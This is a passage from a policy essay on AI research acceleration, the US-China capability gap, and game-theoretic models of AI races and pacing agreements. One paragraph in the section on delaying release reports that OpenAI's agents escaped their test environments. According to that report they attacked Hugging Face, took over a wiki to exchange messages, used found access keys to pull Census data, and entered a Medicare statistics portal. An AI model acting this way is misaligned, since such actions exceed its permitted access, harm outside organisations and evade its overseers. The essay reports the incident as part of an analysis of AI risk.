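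Even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and their labour is only one input to research. But the figure is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been rising. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note on the paper, two METR researchers (METR, 2026) called the calibration a first draft and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

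### How much research AI is doing

Anthropic published its own measure in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. In more than 90% of the work, AI at least collaborated with people by doing large parts of a task, but it did not work fully autonomously in any area, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

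Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic used AI to rate AI's work and that companies have no standard method for such measurements. The share of work that AI leads also does not show how much faster research goes. If Claude leads routine tasks while people still make the difficult decisions, its 26% of the work may account for much less than 26% of the progress.

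In the same month, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* to have built an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled person a few days. The company relied on its own measurements. Because people must still choose the system's problems, it does not remove the need for experienced researchers.

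The amount of code is an even weaker guide. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. But if researchers spend half their time on other work that gets no faster, even instant coding could at most double their output. Commenters on an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa discussed this limit, and one said that easier coding let his team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

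### METR's estimate of a doubled pace

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

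METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in its training compute. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the work.

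The estimate may be too high because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. Individual productivity is not the same as company-wide progress, and METR had made similar criticisms of an Anthropic staff survey in May.

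Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions either, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that revealing what drives the speedup "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". If he is right, part of the company's lead comes from keeping secret how to use AI in research.

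Anthropic's own published estimates were a speedup of at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and later 1.7 times for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher partly because it included newer unreleased models, so the rise from 1.5 to 1.9 doesn't necessarily mean research sped up by that much in a few weeks. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

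thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads these results as a sign that AI could be improving itself without human help in less than a year. That forecast extends a short and uncertain trend. METR found that people still direct the research, with AI mainly as an assistant. A doubled pace is also compatible with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still make progress faster while companies keep adding staff and chips.

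### What a widening gap would show

If the loop favours the leader, the gap in ability should widen while the compute ratio stays constant. Analysts would have to include unreleased models and measure the gap in capability or as a forward-looking gap, since the backward-looking gap responds slowly. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos Preview.

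The published figures do not clearly show the lead widening so far. At the end of 2026, Chinese models were six to seven months behind, close to their average since 2023. The American companies Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each came first on some test in November, so none was clearly ahead of the others. But these comparisons leave out unreleased models, and the acceleration METR found was only about a year old.

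A wider gap in 2027 would be hard to interpret, because the tighter rules on renting chips and the new defences against distillation could each have caused it even if AI that does AI research had helped both countries equally.

Comparing American companies would avoid some of these problems, since they face no chip controls at home. Outside evaluators could track the scores of unreleased models at several companies, along with each company's research compute. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking related figures, such as the share of a company's research budget spent on capital instead of staff. METR has published such an assessment only for Anthropic, and a doubling of Anthropic's pace can't show whether its rivals have sped up as much.

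## What happens to the gap when the leader slows down

*America First*, an essay written soon after the release of Kimi K3, argues that if Chinese developers make progress by copying American models, as is often claimed, slowing the American models would slow the Chinese ones too, perhaps without a treaty. This conflicts with the assumption, common among opponents of a slowdown, that China would keep its pace and eventually take the lead. The essay admits that its argument is speculative and suggests measuring how much each foreign model depends on the abilities of public American models.

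In December 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that the gap was six to seven months and would be 13 to 14 months without fast-following. By these estimates, following the United States removes about half of the longer gap. ChinaTalk then considered what China would lose if the United States limited what companies can put into research, or if it made them wait longer before releasing models.

### Limits on compute or automated research

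A government could cap the compute that companies use to develop AI, or restrict their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the American lead but not eliminate it. The best models inside American companies would improve more slowly, but China would have less to copy and is short of chips itself.

If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the lag formula implies that a developer that permanently gave up half its training compute would lose about three months. It would lose six months if it gave up three-quarters, and ten if it gave up nine-tenths (author's calculations). These are one-off losses, provided that algorithms keep improving at the old rate.

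Researchers need compute to test better algorithms, so limiting compute might slow algorithmic progress too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that compute, not researchers' labour, is the main bottleneck, so slower growth in compute means slower growth in AI capabilities. The paper notes that this holds only until AI can speed up research without more compute. If the assumption is right, a cap on research compute would shrink the leader's advantage every month, on top of the one-off loss.

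Several groups have proposed such limits. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027. They estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI) by about a year. The Institute for Progress would shift compute and staff away from automated research only after that research passed a threshold for severe risk.

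Another rule from the AI Futures Project would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would have little effect while AI improved slowly and a large effect if it improved fast. But customers could use a new model during those nine months, so a Chinese developer might distil it, or use it for research before the company that built it was allowed to.

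### Longer delays before release

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, companies keep building at full speed but must test finished models for longer before releasing them. Suppose China gains six months of progress by following the United States. If American companies hold their models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore expects the true gap to last and thinks it might widen.

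It helps to separate the models inside companies from the models the public can use. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead and developers in both countries release their models immediately, but then the American companies start waiting six months before releasing theirs.

If Chinese developers do not depend on American models at all, they stay seven months behind the best American models, which are unreleased, but the gap between public models shrinks to one month. If they depend on American models completely, they eventually fall 13 months behind the unreleased models and stay seven months behind the public ones.

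A delay could still reduce the leader's revenue, which pays for chips. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose sales but doubts that Chinese rivals would gain all of them. Rivals could also still follow the leader during a delay, because a researcher could take an idea to another company or a spy could steal an unreleased model.

### How dependence changes the seven-month example

Suppose again that a leader seven months ahead drops to half speed. If the follower keeps its old pace, it catches up after 14 months and the leader gains seven months for safety.

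Suppose half of the follower's pace comes from following the leader (this example is the author's own illustration). When the leader slows to half speed, that part falls from 0.5 to 0.25, while the follower's own research still adds 0.5. The follower now moves at three-quarters of its old pace and the leader at half, so the gap closes by a quarter of a month each month and the follower catches up after 28 months. The leader makes 14 months' worth of progress in that time, so slowing down gains it 14 extra months instead of seven.

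Suppose a share d of the follower's pace comes from following the leader, and the leader runs at a fraction r of full speed. The gap closes by (1 − d)(1 − r) months each month, and a lead of L months gives the leader L/(1 − d) months for safety. This gain doesn't depend on how far the leader slows down, but it rises steeply with d.

| Share of the follower's pace that comes from following | Months until it catches a leader at half speed | Months gained for safety |
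|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 7 |
| A quarter | 19 | 9 |
| Half | 28 | 14 |
| Three-quarters | 56 | 28 |

A gain of 14 months is probably near the upper limit. It roughly equals ChinaTalk's estimate of how far behind China would be without any help, but after a slowdown Chinese developers could still copy existing American models. The AI Futures Project puts the current lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely.

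The example also assumes that the follower slows down immediately. In practice, it would have a stock of recent models and methods to work through. If that kept the follower at full speed for the first six months, the gap would shrink to four months before the follower slowed down. In that case, the follower would catch up after 22 months, and the leader would gain 11 months.

Other omissions could change the result more. The example treats the leader as a single developer, so it applies to the United States only if the main American companies slow down together. It ignores theft, which could end the lead in a day. It also assumes the follower always depends on the leader to the same degree, although a follower has less to copy as it gets closer. And it assumes the follower doesn't respond to the slowdown by doing more research of its own.

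### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Events in the autumn of 2026 partly tested how much Chinese developers depend on American technology. Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation harder, and on 19 November a US Commerce Department rule began requiring licences for some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies.

Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* quotes an unnamed source who blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation. The source said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. In that case, its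 next flagship, Kimi K4, might arrive around mid-2027.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that defences against distillation will probably take effect sooner than limits on rented chips, because the defences hamper the later stages of training, which developers use to update existing models. Limits on rented chips mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. If he is right, delaying American releases would soon slow China's smaller updates, but slowing its flagships would be harder without restricting chips.

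These delays suggest that Chinese developers depend on American technology, but they don't show how much. The evidence comes from anonymous sources, and the two measures arrived close together. The chip rule can hardly be the main reason a model missed its date in the same month, although data centres may have turned customers away in advance. American companies kept advancing throughout, so Chinese developers still had new models to try to match.

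### Parrack's compute argument

Parrack reaches a similar conclusion starting from chips. He estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable AI. The square root of 3.5 is about 1.87, so his figures imply that research speed rises roughly as the square root of compute.

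The American developer would need only 29% of its compute (1/3.5) to match its rival's research speed. It could use the other 71% for safety, security and serving customers. Parrack also suggests that the developer could use twice as much research compute as its rival. By the square-root rule, its research would be 1.4 times as fast as the rival's, and it would still have 43% of its compute for other things.

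The same rule gives a rough estimate of the effect of a 15% cap. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research. Cutting that share to 15% would slow its research to about 48% of its previous speed, close to the half speed in the seven-month example. If its Chinese counterpart used 64%, the American company would then do research at about nine-tenths of the Chinese company's speed.

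But a leader can match its rival's research speed and still lose ground, because the follower also gains from copying. Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind American ones on average. If they do research at only 1/1.9 (about 53%) of the American speed, nearly half of their progress must come from something other than their own research. That fits the assumption in the seven-month example, though Parrack's figures are rough.

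If the American developer slowed its research to the Chinese developer's pace, the Chinese developer would still catch up in about 28 months by copying. To keep its lead for longer, the American developer would have to use more than 29% of its compute or stop some of the copying.

Parrack takes copying and theft seriously, and he wants companies to use the time gained by slowing down to improve their security. The AI Futures Project likewise thinks that slowing down while improving security quickly could leave the United States with a larger lead once AI surpasses people.

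He also thinks a steadier pace might not reduce speed, because accidents cause delays. By his account, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. This is a good argument for a mild slowdown. But a company that loses two months a year to accidents is still running at five-sixths of its full speed, so avoiding accidents would not make up for running at half speed.

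### Pooled chips, failed controls and an accidental loss

Parrack raises three objections to his own argument. One is that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged that China had enough chips to match the leading American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000. It also projects that a frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue, which would make matching the United States harder.

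Parrack's nine-to-one ratio only partly answers this objection. If China put half its compute into one research project, the project would have compute equal to about 5.6% of the American total. An American company with a fifth of the country's compute could match that with 28% of its chips. A company with a tenth would need 56%, which leaves much less for safety. Several American companies could pool their chips too, but they would need the government's help or at least its permission.

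Another objection is that export controls might fail during the slowdown. His argument could still hold in the short run, because the large American technology companies are outspending their Chinese counterparts by about 7.5 to one. It would be weaker if the slowdown lasted into the 2030s, when China may make advanced chips itself. The controls also depend on enforcement. VOA reports guidance under which some overseas data centres already serving Chinese companies must get permission to continue after 17 February 2027, with officials deciding case by case.

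A slowdown could weaken export controls. If American developers bought fewer chips, Nvidia would have more reason to press for sales to China. Parrack's proposal largely avoids this problem because companies could keep buying chips to serve customers.

His last objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. Parrack's argument offers a fallback, because even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many of them. If China used half its compute for research and the United States used the same amount of compute for research, the United States would have 17 times as much left as China. That would allow several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker.

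This is reassuring if the models are equal, but less so if China's are better. In the Chrome hacking test, the best American models often succeeded and Kimi K3 never did, and running nine copies of Kimi K3 might not have helped. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead, but new chips and training runs take months, so the United States would need early warning.

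### A follower that does more of its own research

Chinese developers might respond to a slowdown by doing more of their own research. In the seven-month example, the follower drops to three-quarters speed. To get back to full speed, it would have to raise its own research contribution from 0.5 to 0.75. Under the square-root rule, that 50% increase takes 2.25 times as much research compute. The leader's gain would then fall from 14 months back to seven.

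A single Chinese developer would struggle to find that much compute while losing access to rented chips, but a national project might manage it. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, expects China's other strengths, its electricity and returning researchers, to matter little during a slowdown. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had only a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic.

Some developers are already adapting. Z.ai built GLM-5.4, released in November, on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and says a new design lets it perform like models three or four times its size. The Business Times reports that Moonshot is trying to rent more chips in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using theirs for training. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

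The Hindustan Times suggests that American companies may regret cutting off distillation, because they could be better off if Chinese firms distill their models than if those firms learn to reach the frontier independently. Some Chinese researchers think AI that builds its own successors will need sophisticated infrastructure that distillers won't have. ByteDance accepted that it would fall behind when it gave up distillation, so self-reliance slows a company down at first. A slowdown of a few months would probably be too short for Chinese developers to recover from that setback, but one of several years would give them time to develop for themselves what they now copy.

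The leader might not notice this happening. Published indexes date Chinese models by their release, which works reasonably well now because ChinaTalk reports evidence that Chinese developers rush their models out. But a follower may have strategic reasons to hide its progress. If a Chinese developer began holding its models back for six months, an American government that measured a four-month lead over the public ones would actually be two months behind, unless it had better models of its own in reserve.

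Outside checks would help only with companies that accept them. Larsen and Dean want companies to log how they use their chips and let an independent auditor verify the published totals. These audits could show American companies that their domestic rivals were keeping to a limit, but would not warn them about a Chinese project that refused to take part.

### Delaying release and delaying development

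Delaying a model's release is the policy most likely to preserve the lead, but it does little about the danger inside AI companies. A delay keeps the new model away from criminals and gives testers more time. But the company can still use the model to build the next one, so, as ChinaTalk itself says, the delay isn't pacing.

Keeping the models from customers would not have prevented OpenAI's accidents in the summer of 2026, because the agents were already running inside the company. Parrack lists several cases in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments. Besides attacking Hugging Face, they took over a German software wiki to exchange messages, used access keys they had found online to pull US Census data, and got into a private portal for Australian Medicare statistics. OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour.

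In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi is glad that OpenAI is deliberately slowing development, and treats the release of models it has already built as a separate decision. The essay also quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who suspects that new models will be private by default once AI is doing most AI research. If so, a law that governed only releases would not cover many of the most capable models.

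ChinaTalk suggests the government could combine release delays with limits on compute or research methods. The limits would slow development inside the companies, while the delays would give Chinese developers less to copy. To reduce the danger inside a company during a delay, the government would also have to restrict how the company used the unreleased model, especially for AI research.

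## What models of AI races say a leader will do

A lead gives a developer time, but the developer must choose to use that time for safety. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of this choice. In each model, competitors can gain from speed and lose from a disaster. The modeller looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own. The models' results differ on whether a larger lead makes the leader more careful, mostly because the models make different assumptions about when the race ends and what competitors know about each other.

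### How a lead pays for safety

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds another team winning. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

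Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth less than s − Δ to it. Losing is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking the leader therefore pays only if s is greater than Δ/e, and the leader can safely choose:

s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ is at least e

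With e = 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. A leader that is 0.8 ahead reduces it to 20%. With e = 0.5, the chance is 80% for the smaller lead and zero for the larger one.

A lead of 1 in this model is just enough to go from no precautions to complete safety, so the model measures the lead relative to the safety tax. A seven-month lead would count as 1 if complete safety took seven extra months, but only 0.1 if it took 70. If the teams are bitter enemies, the leader can slow down for safety by as much as its whole lead, but no more. When enmity is lower, the leader can slow down by more than its lead, because the second team has less to gain by overtaking.

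This is the clearest formal support for the idea that a lead helps safety, but it applies only to a race that ends when somebody wins and in which only the winner's AI can do harm. Neither condition fits 2026 well, since first place keeps changing hands and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during the race. In the model, teams also can't copy each other, although copying is much of what keeps Chinese developers close.

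### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the danger

In the same model, more information can, surprisingly, make disaster more likely. For two teams with e = 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both capabilities are public.

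In a two-team race, a team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has an even chance of winning, so cutting safety would expose it to a disaster half the time in return for slightly better odds. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. If both teams' capabilities are public, even a strong leader cuts safety when the second team is close.

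Public information is sometimes safer than private information. If e is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the risk is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports that in a later model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, publishing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a fiercely competitive race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

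AI companies in 2026 are somewhere between the private and public cases, because they can see their rivals' scores on released models but not on unreleased ones. They can also change course when a rival does something new, whereas the teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level only once.

### When cheaper compute buys safety

Jensen and colleagues ask what happens when a government or a cloud company changes the price of compute. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

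p = B × (performance compute)^β

s = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ p^θ

Here p is a developer's performance, and its chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. The odds that it avoids causing a disaster are s. A and B are constants, and α and β measure how strongly safety and performance, respectively, respond to compute. The safety tax, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

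Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the odds rise by 19% if θ is 0.5 and fall by 16% if θ is 1.5. When identical developers all get cheaper compute, safety rises if θ is below α/β, but if θ is above α/β, speed rises and safety falls.

Giving only one developer a small discount on compute can make a disaster more likely, because the developer uses much of the extra compute to compete. A very large discount leaves its rivals practically unable to keep up, so the developer can stop worrying about performance and put its cheap compute into safety. The risk of disaster approaches zero as the developer's price for compute approaches zero.

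This supports the case for a large lead but not for a small one. Export controls make compute scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, which has a similar effect on the balance between China and the United States. But the leading American companies face similar prices, so subsidizing all of them would still leave them competing with each other.

Subsidising a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually helps, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful often makes a disaster more likely. A government that wants to favour American developers because they are more careful would need to know how much more careful they are.

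These results come from numerical solutions for chosen values, and nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. The model also treats compute as the only input and, like Armstrong's, leaves out copying.

### Two companies that can respond to each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two profit-seeking companies that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, the level of capability that researchers know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. Whenever the more capable company is above the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits forever.

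A company's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which summarises the danger the companies would face if both raced from the threshold:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), they race, and they can't sustain permanent pacing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
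- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing all the time is not.

If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. With a hazard of 0.9, both companies would be better off if both paced, but neither gains by slowing down alone against a rival that always races. In one example, a company slightly ahead gets 0.3448 if it never slows and 0.3396 if it slows until its rival catches up and then resumes racing, so it keeps racing for a gain of about 1.5%.

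In the pacing equilibrium, the leader gives up its lead because the follower will slow down too. The leader may race a little further first, but then it slows or pauses while the follower catches up, and eventually both companies advance at the same pace as the safety threshold. If the threshold is too far behind, the leader never stops, because waiting would take too long and its existing models would remain dangerous throughout. The leader's decision depends on how far AI is ahead of safety research as well as on the size of its lead.

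Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to make companies slow down.

Secrecy makes it harder to keep both companies pacing. Suppose each paces at a fraction g of full speed and sees the other's new capabilities only after L months. One company can race during that time and build a lead of L(1 − g) months of full-speed progress before its rival finds out. If g is 0.5 and the delay is six months, the lead is three months. The rival can then start racing too, but the cheater keeps its head start.

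At low hazard, pacing fails however short the delay is. At high hazard, pacing can survive any delay, because racing is too dangerous even for the cheater. At intermediate hazard, it works only if the delay is short enough. With the same values of α, β and g, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest workable delay about seven times as long (author's calculation).

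Information was dangerous in Armstrong's model, but it helps in this one because a company is less likely to cheat if its rival can see the cheating and respond. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay. METR's published assessment of Anthropic is a start, but both sides of an agreement would need a similar assessment.

The result depends on companies recognising the danger, because they will race if they believe the hazard is low, even when it is high. The model also has only two companies, and its safety threshold rises at the same rate whatever they spend. A leader can wait for safety research but can't use its lead to do more of it, so the model omits a central part of Amodei's plan.

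### Separating the reasons for racing

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that start level. They compete through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research throughout.

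Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risks of catastrophe added together. A company accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard by at least:

r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

The first term reflects impatience, where r is the monthly discount rate. The second arises because each of the N companies counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The third reflects competition for a commercial prize, where π is the prize's share of the industry's value and κ is how much arriving early improves the odds of winning it.

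In his example the terms are 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.075. A racing company therefore demands about 33 times as much safety from a month of delay as it would under one rule for everyone, when only impatience counts. The simulated results differ accordingly:

| Situation | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
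| One company cuts to 0.06%, and the others respond | 35% at the other two | Not given | 57% |
| Arriving early doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule covers all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One company acting alone achieves only 27% of the reduction in risk that a rule for all companies would. Extra safety spending also leads to more racing. If every company had to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing companies would put all their remaining compute into capability research, and the risk would fall only to 54%. For this reason, Gan expects little slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies promised on 29 September 2026 to adopt safety controls and audits but did not agree to limit their speed.

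His most surprising result is that if every company published its capability research immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Companies in this model are most careful when a lead is impossible, whereas in Armstrong's model a large lead makes the leader careful. In practice, companies publish later and less completely, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

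The contest looks so important partly because of how Gan set up the example. He took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing companies use half their compute for capability research, and chose κ to produce that behaviour. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule if it is done first, but only 39% if it is done second. Those figures fall to 69% and 20% if the risk at full speed is 25%.

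With his value of κ, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. Anthropic's rapid growth while it trailed on the ECI suggests that being first may matter less. If κ were half as large, the companies would use only 8% of their compute for capability research, and the risk would be 49%. But companies act on their beliefs about the prize, and they may believe being first matters a great deal.

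### How long a country can stop alone

A second paper by Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the leader a head start and lets the follower copy. Each month the follower adds its own research and also closes a fixed share of the gap by copying. When the leader stops, there is less left to copy each month, so the follower slows down as it approaches. If u is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops, the follower catches up after:

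lead in months × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

With a seven-month lead and half the follower's progress coming from copying, u is 1 and the follower needs 9.7 months to catch up. The simpler example in the previous section gave 14 months because it assumed that copying stopped as soon as the leader did. Gan's version is more realistic for a full stop, since the follower can keep learning from what the leader has already built.

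If the leader instead slowed to half speed, it would progress as fast as the follower does through its own research, so in Gan's model the follower would never overtake it. The lead would still shrink, from seven months' worth of progress to 2.6 months' worth after 14 months and about one after 28, leaving the leader little time to react to a surprise.

In Gan's main simulation, the follower is six months behind and would take 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. If both countries race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. If the leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research, the chance falls to 29%.

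Those figures assume that the first country to reach the end of the takeoff period removes the danger from the other country's AI. If the follower continues and its AI remains dangerous, the pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. Nobody knows whether the winner could protect the world from a rival's AI, and this assumption affects the result more than the pause does.

A longer lead reduces the risk if the leader uses it to pause. Halving the rate of copying adds about three months to the catch-up time, and the risk falls to 18% if the leader pauses for as long as it can. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds just over one month, and the risk falls to 24% if the leader does the same.

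A domestic rule that makes companies do research with older models, like one proposed by the AI Futures Project, raises the risk from 80% to 87% because it slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous and the follower can catch up. Limiting capability research to 5% of compute and putting 25% into safety, as the project also suggested, lowers the risk to 41% because it spreads the delay over the whole period.

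### How chip growth weakens an agreement

If both countries agree to pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but they keep adding chips. A follower that secretly broke the agreement would then need less and less time to reach the leader's paused models, and the leader would have only that long to discover the breach and respond. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years.

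Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for getting away with a breach and 1 for an open race. If a breach caught in time leads to an open race, and the chance of this is q, cheating has an average payoff of 3.2 − 2.2q. This equals 2.5 when q is about 0.32, so inspectors need only about a one-in-three chance of catching a breach in time to deter cheating.

As the available time shrinks, they have to work harder to keep that chance. Eventually the inspections cost more than either country gains from the agreement. With Gan's chosen costs, that happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it means the countries never sign. If both countries also do the same verified safety research, the agreement is worth more to them and lasts 25.5 months.

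An advantage in chips therefore helps sustain an agreement. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and at the original inspection cost there would be no agreement. But China would also need time to respond to an American breach, which Gan fixes at 12 months. If that time instead shrinks as chips accumulate, the agreement may last only 12.4 months.

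The five-year pause in Plan A would outlast all these dates. But the time to respond shrinks only because research capacity grows, so limits on new chips would slow or stop this. A pause that restricts training but lets both countries keep building data centres would be much harder to maintain.

### Which inputs have evidence behind them

Gan describes his examples as illustrations, and only some of the inputs are close to anything analysts have measured.

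| Input | Gan's value | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's distance behind | Six months | Six to seven months in estimates from December 2026 |
| Time to catch a halted leader | 12 months | The AI Futures Project's judgement, since no leader has halted |
| Follower's initial progress from copying | 81%, implied by the two values above | About half, judging by ChinaTalk's estimates |
| Growth in compute | Doubles every six months | The record for a single data centre doubles every seven months |
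| Compute used for capability research in a race | 50% | 64% in an example by Larsen and Dean |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75%, with 25% as a lower case | Only expert judgements |

The direction of the results is more reliable than the dates and percentages. More chips will shorten the time to respond under a wide range of values, but the figure of 18.9 months depends on payoffs and inspection costs that Gan chose.

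### When a front-runner and a laggard would both pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each country's own interest. In their model, two states choose between pausing, which makes a disaster impossible if they win, and racing, which carries a 15% risk. A safe victory is worth 1, and a disaster costs C. If its rival is willing to pause, a state prefers to pause too when:

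C ≥ [W ÷ (1 − s)] × [1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)] × q − 1

Here, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), W is the winner's advantage, s is the safety of racing (0.85), and σ is how uncertain the race is. q is the chance that the rival would win if both states made the same choice. If the loser gets nothing (W = 1) and σ is 0.1, the condition becomes C ≥ 5.18q − 1.

For two equal states, q is 0.5, so each would join a mutual pause if a disaster is at least 1.59 times as bad as victory is good. Now give one state a lead of 0.2, which raises its chance of winning to 88%. It would join a mutual pause at any cost of disaster, but the laggard would join only if C is at least 3.56. A second formula gives the cost at which a state pauses even if its rival races. Together they produce these outcomes (author's calculations):

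| Cost of disaster (C) | Equal states | One state 0.2 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Front-runner pauses, laggard races |
| 4 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

At C = 2, a lead prevents a mutual pause because the laggard's best chance is to race while the front-runner is being careful. At C = 4, a lead helps bring about a mutual pause. The front-runner is willing to pause whatever its rival does, so the laggard doesn't have to trust the front-runner and prefers to pause as well.

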